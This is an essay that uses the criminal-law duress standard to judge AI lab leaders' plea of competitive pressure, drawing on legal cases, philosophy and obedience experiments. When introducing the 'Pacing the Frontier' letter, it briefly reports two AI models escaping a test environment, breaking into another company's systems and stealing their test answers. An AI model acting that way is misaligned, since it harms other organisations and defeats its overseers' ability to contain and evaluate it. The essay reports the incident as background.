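# The person-of-reasonable-firmness standard applied to AI lab leaders

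## The legal test and the plea it is used to judge

The person of reasonable firmness is an imaginary figure in American criminal law. Jurors compare a defendant with this figure when he pleads duress, the defence that he committed a crime because of a threat that nobody could fairly expect him to withstand. They acquit him if someone with reasonable strength of will, in the same situation, would also have given in, even if the crime harmed an innocent person.

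The phrase "person of reasonable firmness" comes from the Model Penal Code, which was written for state legislatures to borrow from. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted it in 1962. By 1983, thirty-four states had enacted new codes that drew on it at least in part, according to the foreword to the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985).

The test can also serve outside court as a standard of blame. Many lab leaders (the executives, senior researchers and directors who can affect whether an AI company continues) say that a slower pace might be safer but that rivals' progress leaves them no real choice except to go on. This plea of competitive pressure resembles a plea of duress because both rest on the claim that the pressure came from outside and that anyone would have yielded to it. The test of reasonable firmness is meant for judging whether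 anyone would have yielded, or should have.

### The words of section 2.09

Section 2.09(1) of the Code gives a defence to a person who committed an offence "because he was coerced" into it by the use or threat of unlawful force "against his person or the person of another". The force or threat must also be one that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist".

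Duress first requires unlawful force or a threat of it. Section 3.11 of the Code defines unlawful force as force, including confinement, that someone uses without the victim's consent and that amounts to a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim could sue). The force is still unlawful if the person using it has a defence such as youth or lack of mental capacity, so a threat from a deranged man counts. Lawful pressure does not count, however heavy it is. In the encyclopedia article *Excuse*, the legal scholar Katz gives the example of a man who robs a bank because he will otherwise default on his mortgage and lose his house, and who cannot plead duress.

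The threat must also be to a person, so a threat to wreck someone's car falls outside the section. Katz, describing the law in general, doubts that a threat to a close friend's daughter would be enough, but the Code's phrase "the person of another" doesn't limit who that other person can be.

The test also requires that the defendant acted "because" of the threat. A man who would have committed the fraud anyway, for the money, cannot rely on a threat that happened to arrive in the same week.

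The remaining element is the firmness clause. The explanatory note to the section calls the standard "partially objective", meaning that a defendant does not succeed merely by showing that he was coerced. An unusually timid man who tells the truth about his terror can still lose. The clause also decides more under the Code than its equivalent did under the older common law, when judges generally required a threat of death or serious injury and immediate danger. The drafters dropped both as fixed conditions and left them for the jury to weigh. Apart from a bar on defendants who recklessly put themselves where threats were probable, most of the hard questions in a duress case are now about firmness.

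### Excuse and justification

Duress is an excuse, a plea that admits the act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame, or fully to blame. A justification is a plea that the act was right or permissible in the circumstances. In one of Katz's examples, a gunman will kill a man unless he helps with a burglary, and the man helps. He can plead justification, because a life matters more than someone's silver. In another, an escaping prisoner holds a gun on a driver on a narrow mountain road and will shoot him if he stops. A drunk is lying in the way, and the driver runs him over. The driver can hardly claim to have chosen the lesser evil, since he traded one innocent life for another, but he can plead as an excuse that few people could have done otherwise with a gun pointed at them.

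A defendant with an excuse of this kind still chose to act, rather than moving as if by reflex. The official commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress*, a section that follows the Code closely, describes the defendant's conduct as the result of a "conscious determination". The law does not condemn him for this choice, which he made under pressure.

The Code covers justifications like the burglary one separately, in section 3.02, under the name "choice of evils". The defendant must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid some harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The legislature must not have ruled the justification out. No one needs to have threatened the defendant, and the danger can come from a fire or a flood. The judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater, as the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*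 (2022) explains.

A defendant may raise both defences, and lab leaders often do so without separating them. "If we stop, a less careful company will take the lead and everyone will be worse off" is a choice-of-evils argument. If it is true, the leaders have done nothing that needs excusing, and their strength of will does not matter. "We would have slowed down, but the pressure was too great" is an excuse, which the firmness clause can be used to judge.

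### *State v. Toscano*

The leading example of the test in use is *State v. Toscano* (1977), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case about a chiropractor and a false insurance form. The facts below come from the court's opinion, which mostly gives the defendant's version because the question on appeal was whether a jury should have had the chance to believe it.

William Leonardo ran a ring that staged falls in shops and cinemas and collected quick settlements from the insurers. In January 1970 one of his men, Michael Hanaway, faked a fall in a department store and, two days later, another in a theatre. The ring's usual doctor confused the two claims when he spoke to the theatre's insurer, and the adjuster grew suspicious. Leonardo needed another medical practitioner to vouch for the injuries, so he turned to Joseph Toscano. Toscano knew Leonardo's brother as a patient and friend, and knew Leonardo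 by reputation as a violent addict with a gang.

Leonardo telephoned three times. Toscano cut the first call short. In the second, Leonardo said Toscano was "going to do it", and Toscano said he would not. In the third, on a Friday evening, Leonardo reminded Toscano that he had just moved to a place with a very dark entrance, and said that Toscano and his wife would "jump at shadows" when they left it. Toscano thought about calling the police but did not, hoping the trouble would go away. On Sunday morning he handed over a false medical report and a bill. He took no money for it. Soon afterwards he moved again, changed to an unlisted telephone number and applied unsuccessfully for a gun permit. The prosecution argued that he signed because he owed Leonardo's brother gambling debts.

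The trial judge did not let the jury decide between the stories. He held that duress required a "present, imminent and impending" danger, and that Toscano was not in such danger because he had a whole weekend to call the police. The jury convicted Toscano, he was fined $500, and the first appeal court upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed it and ordered a new trial. The court adopted the Code's wording for every crime except murder. It told trial judges to have jurors consider how immediate and how grave the threatened harm was, how serious the crime was, who was in danger, and what chances there were to escape, resist or get official help.

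A juror applying that list to Toscano would find factors on both sides. His crime was fairly small, a false form supporting a false claim (an insurer had paid Hanaway $975 for the department store fall). Leonardo, who had a criminal record, threatened violence against Toscano and his wife. Against the defense, Leonardo never said exactly what he would do or when, and about a day and a half passed between the last call and the handover. Toscano could also have called the police, although he doubted that they could or would protect him. The court held that a jury should decide whether he had acted under duress, by asking whether a person of reasonable firmness would have gone to the police or refused. It also held that the absence of any one factor, such as immediacy, should not settle the matter in advance.

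The court also required the defendant to prove that duress was more likely than not, though one judge dissented on that point. The state's later jury instructions, in New Jersey Courts' *Duress* (1982), instead require the prosecution to disprove duress beyond a reasonable doubt. They also tell jurors to consider the opportunity for official help only "if realistic". Outside a courtroom, nobody has settled who bears the burden of proof. People who agree on the facts can therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they expect lab leaders to prove that the pressure was irresistible or critics to prove that it was not.

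### The plea in its makers' words

The most widely signed statement of the plea is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

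The blogger thezvi reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities then accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that society may need a way to buy time, but that every company and every country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the tools for pacing the whole field do not exist. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where the frontier means the most capable models. They do not ask any company to slow down now.

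akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day and was 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories are a small share of the companies' workforces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's by a rough calculation that thezvi quotes.

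The seniority of the signatories matters more here than their number, because some of the people describing the pressure also decide how their companies respond to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

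Axios compares AI lab leaders' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The companies might all be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows down alone risks losing its customers and its lead. Anthropic had made a similar point in a June blog post, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, which said that without global coordination, companies and governments will face "difficult decisions about safety while under competitive and geopolitical pressures".

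The letter itself claims only that there is pressure, and the comments signatories attached to it vary in how much they claim. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton of Google feels that competition constrains all the labs to keep their work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is a much weaker claim than "can't". A person who cannot stop has an excuse almost by definition, but one who is unwilling to stop still has to explain why the pressure made that decision forgivable.

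The letter contains no admission of wrongdoing either. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed it but said he does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Swante Scholz of Google comes closer to an admission, writing that he worries his company is feeding a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. For most signatories, then, the excuse is conditional, and they would cite the pressure if continuing turned out to be wrong.

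### Why the plea fails in law, and what survives

The plea fails as a legal defence because competition is not unlawful force. A rival that trains a better model commits no crime or tort against anybody's person. "Coerced" is probably the wrong word anyway, since the rival, unlike Leonardo, would be delighted if the other company stopped. The commercial losses that lab leaders fear are also of a kind that judges have long rejected as grounds for duress. The court in *Toscano* cites two cases in which the threatened loss of a job did not amount to duress and another in which the prospect of "financial ruin" did not.

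The firmness clause can still apply without the force requirement, because the two rest on different reasons. Katz reports why the Code's drafters insisted on a human threat. If a gunman forces a driver to run over a drunk, the state can prosecute the gunman. If the driver's brakes fail and he hits the drunk because the only alternative is to swerve into an abyss, excusing him leaves nobody to prosecute. This reason concerns whom to punish and has no bearing on how hard the choice was, which is almost the same for both drivers. Katz notes that critics of the rule ask why anything should matter except whether the driver deserves punishment. The drafters' reason for having the defence at all was that judges should not condemn a man for failing a standard they could not be sure of meeting themselves, and it applies equally to both drivers.

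The source of the pressure can therefore be left out when judging blame. One can accept that the competition is real and as intense as lab leaders say, and ask whether a person of reasonable firmness in their position would have withstood it.

Nearly everyone in business is under competitive pressure, and the force requirement keeps their pleas out of court. Without it, a manufacturer who skimps on safety because his rivals do might seem to have an excuse as good as Toscano's. But the judges who rejected the job-loss cases also relied on a judgement about firmness. As the court in *Toscano* describes the older cases, judges assumed that threats to property could not overcome the will of a person of ordinary courage. That assumption puts lab leaders in a weak starting position, at least when the threatened loss is money, a job or market share.

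One item on the *Toscano* list helps the lab leaders more. Toscano had a weekend to seek official help and didn't, whereas the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did ask for help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that the letter almost seemed like "a call for help". The letter is some evidence that they sincerely feel the pressure. But a juror would also want to know what they did while waiting for an answer, and the companies went on building.

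## What "unable to resist" means

Joseph Toscano could have refused to hand over the false medical report. He had refused Leonardo once already, on the telephone, and he had a weekend to think. Like most people who give in to threats, he considered what would happen if he refused and decided to comply. Yet the Model Penal Code's test for duress is whether a person of reasonable firmness would have been "unable to resist". If "unable" meant what it means for someone having a seizure, almost nobody who pleads duress would succeed, so lawyers and philosophers have looked for another meaning.

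The three main readings of "unable to resist" are that the threat destroyed the person's power to choose, that most people would have given in, and that nobody could fairly expect the person to hold out.

A case from *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024), an article on the theory of excuses, shows how much these readings differ. A mobster threatens to slash a witness's face unless he lies in court to clear a member of the gang. The witness takes the threat seriously but is not certain the mobster will carry it out. He could lie low or go to the authorities, though he doubts they would protect him fully and suspects that asking them would make the mobster angrier. He also fears for his children, and he decides to lie.

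### Three readings of one threat

Judges have often described duress as the breaking of a person's will. In *Regina v. Hudson* (1971), which Katz quotes in *Excuse*, an English court spoke of threats that had "overborne" the will of the accused, so that the crime was no longer his voluntary act. On this reading the witness has no defence, because he compared his options, went to court and lied on purpose.

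In *A Utilitarian Theory of Duress* (1999), Hill poses a dilemma for the overborne-will account. If acting voluntarily means intending the act and moving one's own body to do it, then people who yield to threats act voluntarily and the account is false. If it means having a reasonable alternative, the account may be true, but then somebody has to judge which alternatives were reasonable, and nobody can settle that by examining the person's will.

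The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Duress: A Philosophical Account of the Defense in Law* (1995). She points out that soldiers can train themselves to hold out longer under torture, whereas training is unlikely to do much for an epileptic. The Code covers true involuntariness separately, in Section 2.01, which protects someone whose arm another person moves by force.

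A weaker version of the overborne-will reading holds that fear damages self-control without removing it. This is probably closer to how terror feels. But it would give a defence to a man so frantic about losing his new sports car that he robs a bank to keep it, and Finkelstein thinks the law should not accommodate him. It would also deny a defence to a parent who stays calm and carefully plans the same robbery to save a child.

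The statistical reading appears in the commentary to Hawaii's duress statute, published by the Hawaii State Legislature. The commentary justifies the defence by saying that the law should not condemn what "most persons would do in similar circumstances". The verdict on the witness then depends on how many people would lie in his position, which nobody knows. He goes free if six people in ten would lie for the mobster and is guilty if only four would, although the threat and his fear are the same in both cases. The proportion could also differ from town to town, so the same man would be excused where a gang has frightened everyone for years but might be convicted where a few brave people have set an example.

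Under the normative reading, the test is what people may fairly expect of the witness. The philosopher Craig Agule distinguishes this from literal incapacity in *Distinctive Duress* (2020). He writes that very few threats are impossible for any person of reasonable firmness to resist, but there are many more that we cannot reasonably expect such a person to resist. The German criminal code, which Finkelstein quotes, explicitly adopts the normative reading. Section 35 excuses a person who breaks the law to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty, for himself or someone close to him, unless he "should be expected to cope with the danger".

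A jury applying the normative reading to the witness would weigh how bad and how likely the threatened injury was, what the police could have done and how much harm his lie did. It might excuse or convict him regardless of whether most people would have lied. This reading is vague, and Hill complains that theories of this kind give judges almost no guidance in deciding a new case.

The Code's drafters seem to have intended the normative reading, at least sometimes. According to *Understanding Criminal Law*, their commentary dismisses threats to property or reputation because these "cannot exercise sufficient power" over people of reasonable firmness. This makes more sense as a claim about what people ought to be able to withstand than about what they actually can, since people lie and steal every day to protect their money and reputations.

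### The charge of hypocrisy

The drafters thought a law without the defence would be hypocritical, because it would hold defendants to a standard of courage that judges would not claim they themselves "should and could comply with", as the commentary puts it.

A judge predicts her own behaviour when she affirms that she could comply, and endorses the standard when she affirms that she should. She might be sure that a witness ought to tell the truth and also suspect that she herself would lie to save her face. The drafters would not let her condemn a witness who lied. Taken literally, this lets weak judges lower the standard for everybody else, so the argument works only if judges are reasonably firm and know themselves fairly well.

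The hypocrisy argument also concerns who may blame a person, which is not quite the same question as whether that person is to blame. The distinction hardly matters in court, because a judge speaks for the public, but it matters elsewhere. A researcher who gave up a well-paid post at an AI company rather than continue could blame the company's leaders without hypocrisy. A commentator who would have stayed might have to keep quiet, but the leaders could still be to blame.

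### Aristotle and Hobbes

The idea that some pressure is too great to expect anyone to bear goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book III, chapter 1), he considers a man whom a tyrant orders to do something shameful while holding his parents and children hostage, and a crew that throws its cargo overboard in a storm. Aristotle calls such actions mixed. Nobody would choose them for their own sake, but they are more voluntary than not, because the person acting moves his own limbs and could keep them still. He thinks pardon is appropriate for wrongs of this kind done under "pressure which overstrains human nature and which no one could withstand".

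Aristotle's phrase supports more than one reading. "No one could withstand" is harsher than Hawaii's "most persons", since a single person who held out would defeat the excuse. Hill finds Aristotle ambivalent here, and notes that very little would be excused if he meant physical inability. Finkelstein emphasises "human nature", which she takes to mean the ends that human lives normally serve, above all one's own well-being and that of family and friends. On her interpretation, pressure overstrains human nature when resisting it would mean giving up those ends. Aristotle adds that a man should die rather than commit some acts, such as killing his mother. That limit favours the normative reading, because it concerns what people ought to withstand, regardless of how many would give way.

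The storm example is awkward for lab leaders because the sailors give up property to save lives. A company that keeps scaling, or training ever more capable models, does roughly the reverse if it puts other people's lives at some risk to protect its market position.

Thomas Hobbes gave a different reason for the excuse in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a man who breaks the law "by the terror of present death" is wholly excused, because no law can oblige anyone to abandon his own preservation. Even if a law tried to, the man would reason that he lives longer by obeying the threat, even if he is executed for it later, so punishing him would achieve nothing.

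Katz objects that such people often can be deterred, because the state can threaten something worse than the criminal does. A man who would rob a bank to save a relative from a beating might decide against it if the penalty were twenty years in prison. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued that the law should forbid crime most emphatically when the temptation to commit it is strongest. Finkelstein adds that Hobbes considers only threats of death, although lesser threats can also excuse. For anyone who thinks punishment is partly about desert, it also matters whether the man deserves it, regardless of its deterrent effect.

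Hill defends a more careful version of Hobbes's view. He argues that punishment is an evil, so the state should impose it only where it prevents crime. It prevents little when the threatened person faces a danger so grave and so close that a future trial hardly matters to him. This also explains why people who recklessly get themselves into such situations lose the defence, because the law can deter the earlier recklessness even though it can't deter the final act.

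If the test is whether a penalty could have changed the decision, lab leaders' plea of competitive pressure fails in almost every case, because competition is among the easiest pressures to outweigh. A fine larger than the expected profit from the next model would change the decision, and so would the prospect of prison for directors.

### Why a threat should excuse anyone

Most modern writers start from fairness instead. The best-known account comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and from Joshua Dressler, who wrote *Understanding Criminal Law*. Put together from the summaries that Hill and Agule give, the argument runs as follows:

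1. Blaming someone for a wrong is fair only if she was capable of recognising and acting on the reasons against it, and had a fair opportunity to do so.
2. A threat can leave her capacities intact and still deprive her of a fair opportunity, when her remaining choices are unfair as well as hard.
3. The choices are unfair if we could not fairly expect a person of "nonsaintly moral strength" to resist the threat.
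4. Someone who yields to such a threat is therefore not to blame, although she chose to act and the act was wrong.

Hill objects that the third premise alone determines who is excused. Every defendant who pleads duress intended the act and carried it out, so psychology never distinguishes those with an excuse from those without one. That seems right, but it is less damaging than he supposes. Jurors in negligence cases generally manage to decide what care a reasonable person would have taken, even though that standard is just as loose.

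The second premise is harder to apply to lab leaders. An executive who would lose her job and her company's lead by slowing down faces a hard choice, but it isn't obviously an unfair one, because she entered the field knowing she would have rivals.

*Excuse, justification and collapse* defends a related theory, which explains excuses through normative expectations, or what we may fairly demand of one another. On this theory, an act is wrong if the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it, while a person is to blame for it to the extent that she cared too little about the reasons against it. Fear can make it unfair, or inhumane, to expect anyone to give those reasons their full weight. The witness may then have done wrong by lying, but still have shown the minimum concern that others may demand of him. The theory also allows for partial excuses, since a threat can reduce the concern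 we may expect from someone without eliminating it.

The main problem the article raises is that such excuses may turn into justifications. If we sympathize with the witness enough to demand less of him, we could as easily say that lying in court under a credible threat of violence is permissible. The article's solution works only for criminal law, where a legislature may have institutional reasons for declaring an act wrong that do not affect how much we can fairly expect of a frightened person. The article concedes that in morality there is probably no way to keep excuses from becoming justifications without first settling what makes actions wrong.

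That concession matters for lab leaders because they face a moral question, and no legislature has drawn the line for them. They can move from "the pressure was too much for us" to "it was all right for us to continue", often within one conversation. But a person with an excuse, unlike a person with a justification, still has something to regret and a reason to avoid the same position in future.

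In *Does Duress Justify or Excuse?* (2018), the legal theorist Heidi Hurd doubts that duress belongs among the excuses. She points out that insanity, infancy and involuntary intoxication involve some defect in the particular person and excuse completely, however horrific the act. Duress, like self-defence, is pleaded by competent people who faced a hard choice and deliberately harmed others to benefit themselves or those close to them. Both defences succeed only if the harm done was in some way proportionate to the harm faced, and both are open to anyone else facing the same choice.

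If Hurd is right, lab leaders would have to show that the danger they create for others is proportionate to what they would lose by stopping. They would also have to accept that every rival is allowed to continue for the same reason. But if every company is allowed to continue because the others do, then the entire race is allowed, including the outcome that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say they fear.

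Finkelstein agrees with Hurd that people under duress are competent and choose what they do, but she denies that this makes the act permissible. She argues that if duress depended on doing less harm than the threat would have done, a threat to break someone's finger would excuse a parking violation, yet courts generally require a threat of death or serious injury. Anyone who weighed welfare consistently would also have to ask whether the defendant's life or the victim's was worth more. They might conclude that a rich philanthropist may kill an unemployed man to save himself, which she regards as close to a refutation of the welfare view.

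Her own account relies on character. We encourage people to love their families and friends and to value their own lives, so we cannot expect them to drop these attachments in a rare emergency when doing so would better serve the general good. If a father commits a crime because a gunman is holding his daughter, the crime is wrong, but it comes from a disposition that we want fathers to have. We therefore excuse him without approving of what he did.

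On this account, lab leaders' attachments matter. Loyalty to colleagues whose jobs are at risk might qualify. A wish to be first or to be rich is not among the dispositions Finkelstein has in mind. Leaders who say they continue for humanity's sake could not use her excuse either, because she reserves it for people protecting themselves or those close to them. Anyone who claims to act for the general good must show that the act serves it.

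She also reports the view of George Fletcher, another criminal law theorist, that people may rely in advance on a justification but not on an excuse. A homeowner may plan around her right of self-defence, for example, but not around being too frightened to behave well. Lab leaders who cite competition in advance as a reason for training the next model are therefore using it as a justification, even when it sounds like an excuse.

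Agule's account is the most generous to AI lab leaders. People have limited attention and willpower, he argues, so good people specialise. A good parent notices her own child's distress sooner than a stranger's and finds it harder to ignore. This makes her less alert to other considerations, and occasionally one of those should have decided the matter. She then does wrong because her mind is working as a good parent's mind should. She has no justification, since the reasons against her act outweighed the reasons for it, and no ordinary excuse, since nothing impaired her. But we could not reasonably expect her to have done better, and Agule thinks that is enough for a separate defence, which he calls distinctive duress.

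One of Agule's examples resembles the AI race. Abra, a good mother in a poor but peaceful country, is waiting in a long queue for visas. After listing the pros and cons and deliberating for several weeks, she submits fraudulent papers that move her children ahead of families whose need is just as great. Nobody has threatened her, and the pressure on her comes from her children's future and the length of the queue. Agule would still give her the defence, and he doubts that the moral version of duress should require a threat of unlawful force.

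A chief executive could try the same argument. Her work trains her to watch her rivals and her company's survival, and the interests of distant strangers fall into shadow. It wouldn't help her critics to reply that she has publicly acknowledged the danger, because Agule also covers people who see a reason clearly and fail to act on it. A better reply is that the defence protects only patterns of attention that are good to have. It is good for mothers to be absorbed in their children. It is much less clear that people building a technology they consider dangerous should be absorbed in their competitors. (Agule suggests that a mother's reasonable firmness may differ from a friend's, and the legal philosopher John Gardner likewise tied such standards to roles.)

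Even Abra's excuse looks weaker given that every other parent in the queue has children too. If they all cheated for the same understandable reason, nobody would get ahead and the officials would have to sort through the forgeries.

### What people do under pressure

The statistical reading depends on how often people resist, and psychologists have some evidence about that. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) told 40 volunteers that they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter ordered each of them to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, using a machine with 30 switches that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The victim was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six volunteers continued to the last switch, and 14 stopped before it.

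Before the experiments, Milgram asked psychiatrists, students and other adults to predict the results. He writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected virtually everyone to refuse to obey. The psychiatrists predicted that most people would stop at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out, and that only 4% would reach 300 volts.

Many of the volunteers were visibly distressed, according to teaching material from the Open University, and probably would not have continued without the experimenter's prompts. One prompt, "You have no choice; you must go on", was false, as the 14 volunteers who stopped showed.

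The experimenter didn't threaten the volunteers. Yet on the statistical reading, they have an excuse for giving what they believed were dangerous shocks to a stranger because a scientist told them to continue. It seems more likely that a majority of ordinary people were at least partly to blame for what they did, though some people may accept the excuse out of humility.

Later studies make the statistical reading harder to apply, because most people obey in some experiments and refuse in others. Obedience also varied widely across the 23 versions of Milgram's own experiment. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task, and only 30% followed the orders throughout. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), the number of volunteers who said they had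 deliberately disobeyed an order to give a painful shock ranged from 8 to 24 out of 30, depending on the version of the experiment. The versions differed in details such as whether the volunteers heard a purpose for the experiment and whether they received a reward of five euro cents.

Whether someone is able to resist also depends on what counts as resisting. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) studied 53 military officer cadets. Every cadet refused to give a shock at least once, but only six refused more than 90% of the time. We would conclude that everybody resists if one refusal is enough, but that almost nobody does if refusals must be consistent. It would be similarly unclear whether an AI company had resisted if it delayed one model and released the next four on schedule.

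*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012) is the study most relevant to the hypocrisy argument. An experimenter asked 149 participants to help recruit other students for a distressing experiment on sensory deprivation. They could comply with this unethical request, refuse, or report him to a higher authority. The researchers also described the situation to a separate group of 138 people and asked what they would do.

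| | Share |
|---|---|
| Complied with the request | 77% |
| Refused | 14% |
| Reported the experimenter | 9% |
| Predicted that they themselves would comply | 4% |

If those 138 people were judges, nearly all of them would sincerely say they could meet the standard, and most would probably be wrong. The hypocrisy argument is supposed to protect defendants from judges who demand more than they could manage themselves, but it gives little protection if the judges overestimate themselves this badly. A juror who relies on the statistical reading has the same problem, since in practice he will judge what most people would do by imagining it.

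The predictions do show fairly wide agreement, though, that complying was wrong. In terms of the drafters' two verbs, the group of 138 were poor judges of what they could do but seem to have had little doubt about what they should do. The low rate of resistance among the others is no reason to revise that second judgement.

Bocchiaro and colleagues also found no significant differences in personality between those who complied, those who refused and those who reported. This may mean that ordinary people could refuse without unusual firmness. But the study may also have been too small to detect a difference, since only about 14 people reported the experimenter.

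The participants in all these experiments met the request without warning and had little time to think, which probably accounts for some of their compliance. Lab leaders have had years to think, with lawyers and colleagues to consult, which should make it easier to refuse. But a lab leader who refuses may lose a career, while participants could walk out and lose almost nothing.

### When nearly everyone continues

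The leading AI companies have all kept building more capable models, and most of the people who could try to stop them have stayed. On the overborne-will reading, none of these people has an excuse, because they are still making decisions. They hold meetings, approve budgets and plan training runs months ahead. Leo Gao of OpenAI also describes a decision when he writes that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

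The statistical reading excuses nearly all AI lab leaders, and too easily. Each company that continues adds to the number who yield and so strengthens the others' excuse, which means that a race would excuse its participants once enough of them had joined. The count is also biased. Many people who found the work unacceptable never joined an AI company, or left one, so the remaining leaders are a poor sample of what most people would do in their position. Some of those leaders also continue because they think it is right. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, doubts that the present pace is dangerous yet. He has not been trying to resist the pressure, so his continuing is not evidence that it is hard to resist.

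On the normative reading, the fact that nearly everyone continues is evidence about the pressure but doesn't settle whether they have an excuse. Widespread yielding sometimes shows that resisting would take more sacrifice than anyone may fairly demand, and the usual view is that nobody may demand heroism. But people can also yield in large numbers when they have very little to lose by resisting, as Milgram's volunteers did. To judge whether the industry's leaders have an excuse, one would have to know what they stood to lose and what risks they were imposing on others.

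Suppose most people in a lab leader's position would continue even though they should not. Their conduct would still be wrong. The fact that most people would do the same could at most partly excuse them, because someone who fails where most people fail has revealed nothing unusually bad about himself. It would also be a reason to change the situation, since the experiments suggest that modest changes can turn a minority of resisters into a majority.

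Even a partial excuse may weaken each time it is used. In *Abbot v. The Queen*, a British appeal about a man who took part in a killing on the orders of his commune's leader, the judges imagined a terrorist who forces someone to plant a bomb. If the courts acquit that person, the terrorist can make the same threat again, and the person, now experienced, can give "a repeat performance". Finkelstein likewise sees duress as an exceptional event in an otherwise moral person's life. Competitive pressure, by contrast, recurs with every new model. An executive who gives in once to a rival's unforeseen release has a better claim to sympathy than one who has known for three years that the next release was coming.

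## Which facts about a leader count as part of the situation

The Model Penal Code asks what a person of reasonable firmness would have done "in his situation", which means jurors must consider some facts about the defendant and ignore others. In Joseph Toscano's case, they have to imagine someone with a wife, an enemy and a dark entrance to his home, but they can't take into account any unusual timidity Toscano may have had.

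The Code's drafters, whom Katz quotes in *Excuse*, meant the situation to include "stark, tangible factors" such as size, strength, age and health, but not temperament. A frail man of eighty might have an excuse for giving in to a threat that a young boxer should have resisted, but the boxer could not use his own cowardice as an excuse. Vitiello (2010) writes in *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law* that the drafters deliberately left courts to decide which other facts count. He examines four classic self-defence cases, which raise the same problem, and finds that the courts have not been consistent.

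### Timidity, pliancy and illness in the English cases

English judges use nearly the same test. In *R v Graham* (1982), the defendant said that fear of a man named King had driven him to take part in a killing. The Court of Appeal told jurors in such cases to decide whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed that King would otherwise kill or seriously injure him, and whether "a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the characteristics of the defendant" would have done the same. The second question is a problem because a defendant's characteristics may include a lack of firmness.

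Three later defendants tried to use this. Hegarty wanted doctors to testify that he was "emotionally unstable" and in a "grossly elevated neurotic state". Horne offered psychiatric evidence that he was unusually pliable, and Hurst offered evidence about how sexual abuse in childhood might have affected her. The trial judges refused to admit any of it, and the Court of Appeal upheld them each time. In Horne's case, the court thought that asking jurors to imagine a firm person and then treat him as pliant was "a contradiction in terms".

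In *R v Bowen* (1996), the Court of Appeal reviewed these cases and tried to extract some rules. Cecil Bowen, a taxi driver, had obtained about £20,000 of credit on about forty visits to electrical shops, most of which he did not repay. He said that two men had threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he got them the goods. A psychologist put his IQ at 68 and found him abnormally suggestible, although the prosecution's expert thought he might be faking. The trial judge had jurors compare Bowen with a reasonably firm person of his age and sex, and they convicted him.

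The Court of Appeal dismissed Bowen's appeal. It ruled that mere timidity, pliancy or suggestibility never counts, and neither do the effects of drink, drugs or glue-sniffing. But belonging to a category of people whom jurors think less able to resist pressure can count. The court's examples were young people, pregnant women, people with serious physical disabilities and people with a recognised psychiatric condition. It said sex might also count, but noted that many women would consider themselves as brave as men.

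The law allows for these characteristics for different reasons. A pregnant woman also fears for her unborn child, so the same threat is more serious for her, and a disabled man may be less able to protect himself. Youth and mental illness are allowed for because they can weaken the will, even though the rule against timidity excludes weakness of will. A traumatised defendant seems to differ from a timid one mainly in having a condition that doctors recognise. Requiring a recognised condition is a sensible way to exclude invented frailties, but it does not measure how far a person can help being weak.

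The court's answer about Bowen's IQ is less convincing. His barrister argued that low intelligence might have made it harder for him to seek protection from the police. This was a point about his options, like saying that a disabled man cannot run away. The judges replied that people with low IQs are no less courageous than others, which may well be true but doesn't answer the argument.

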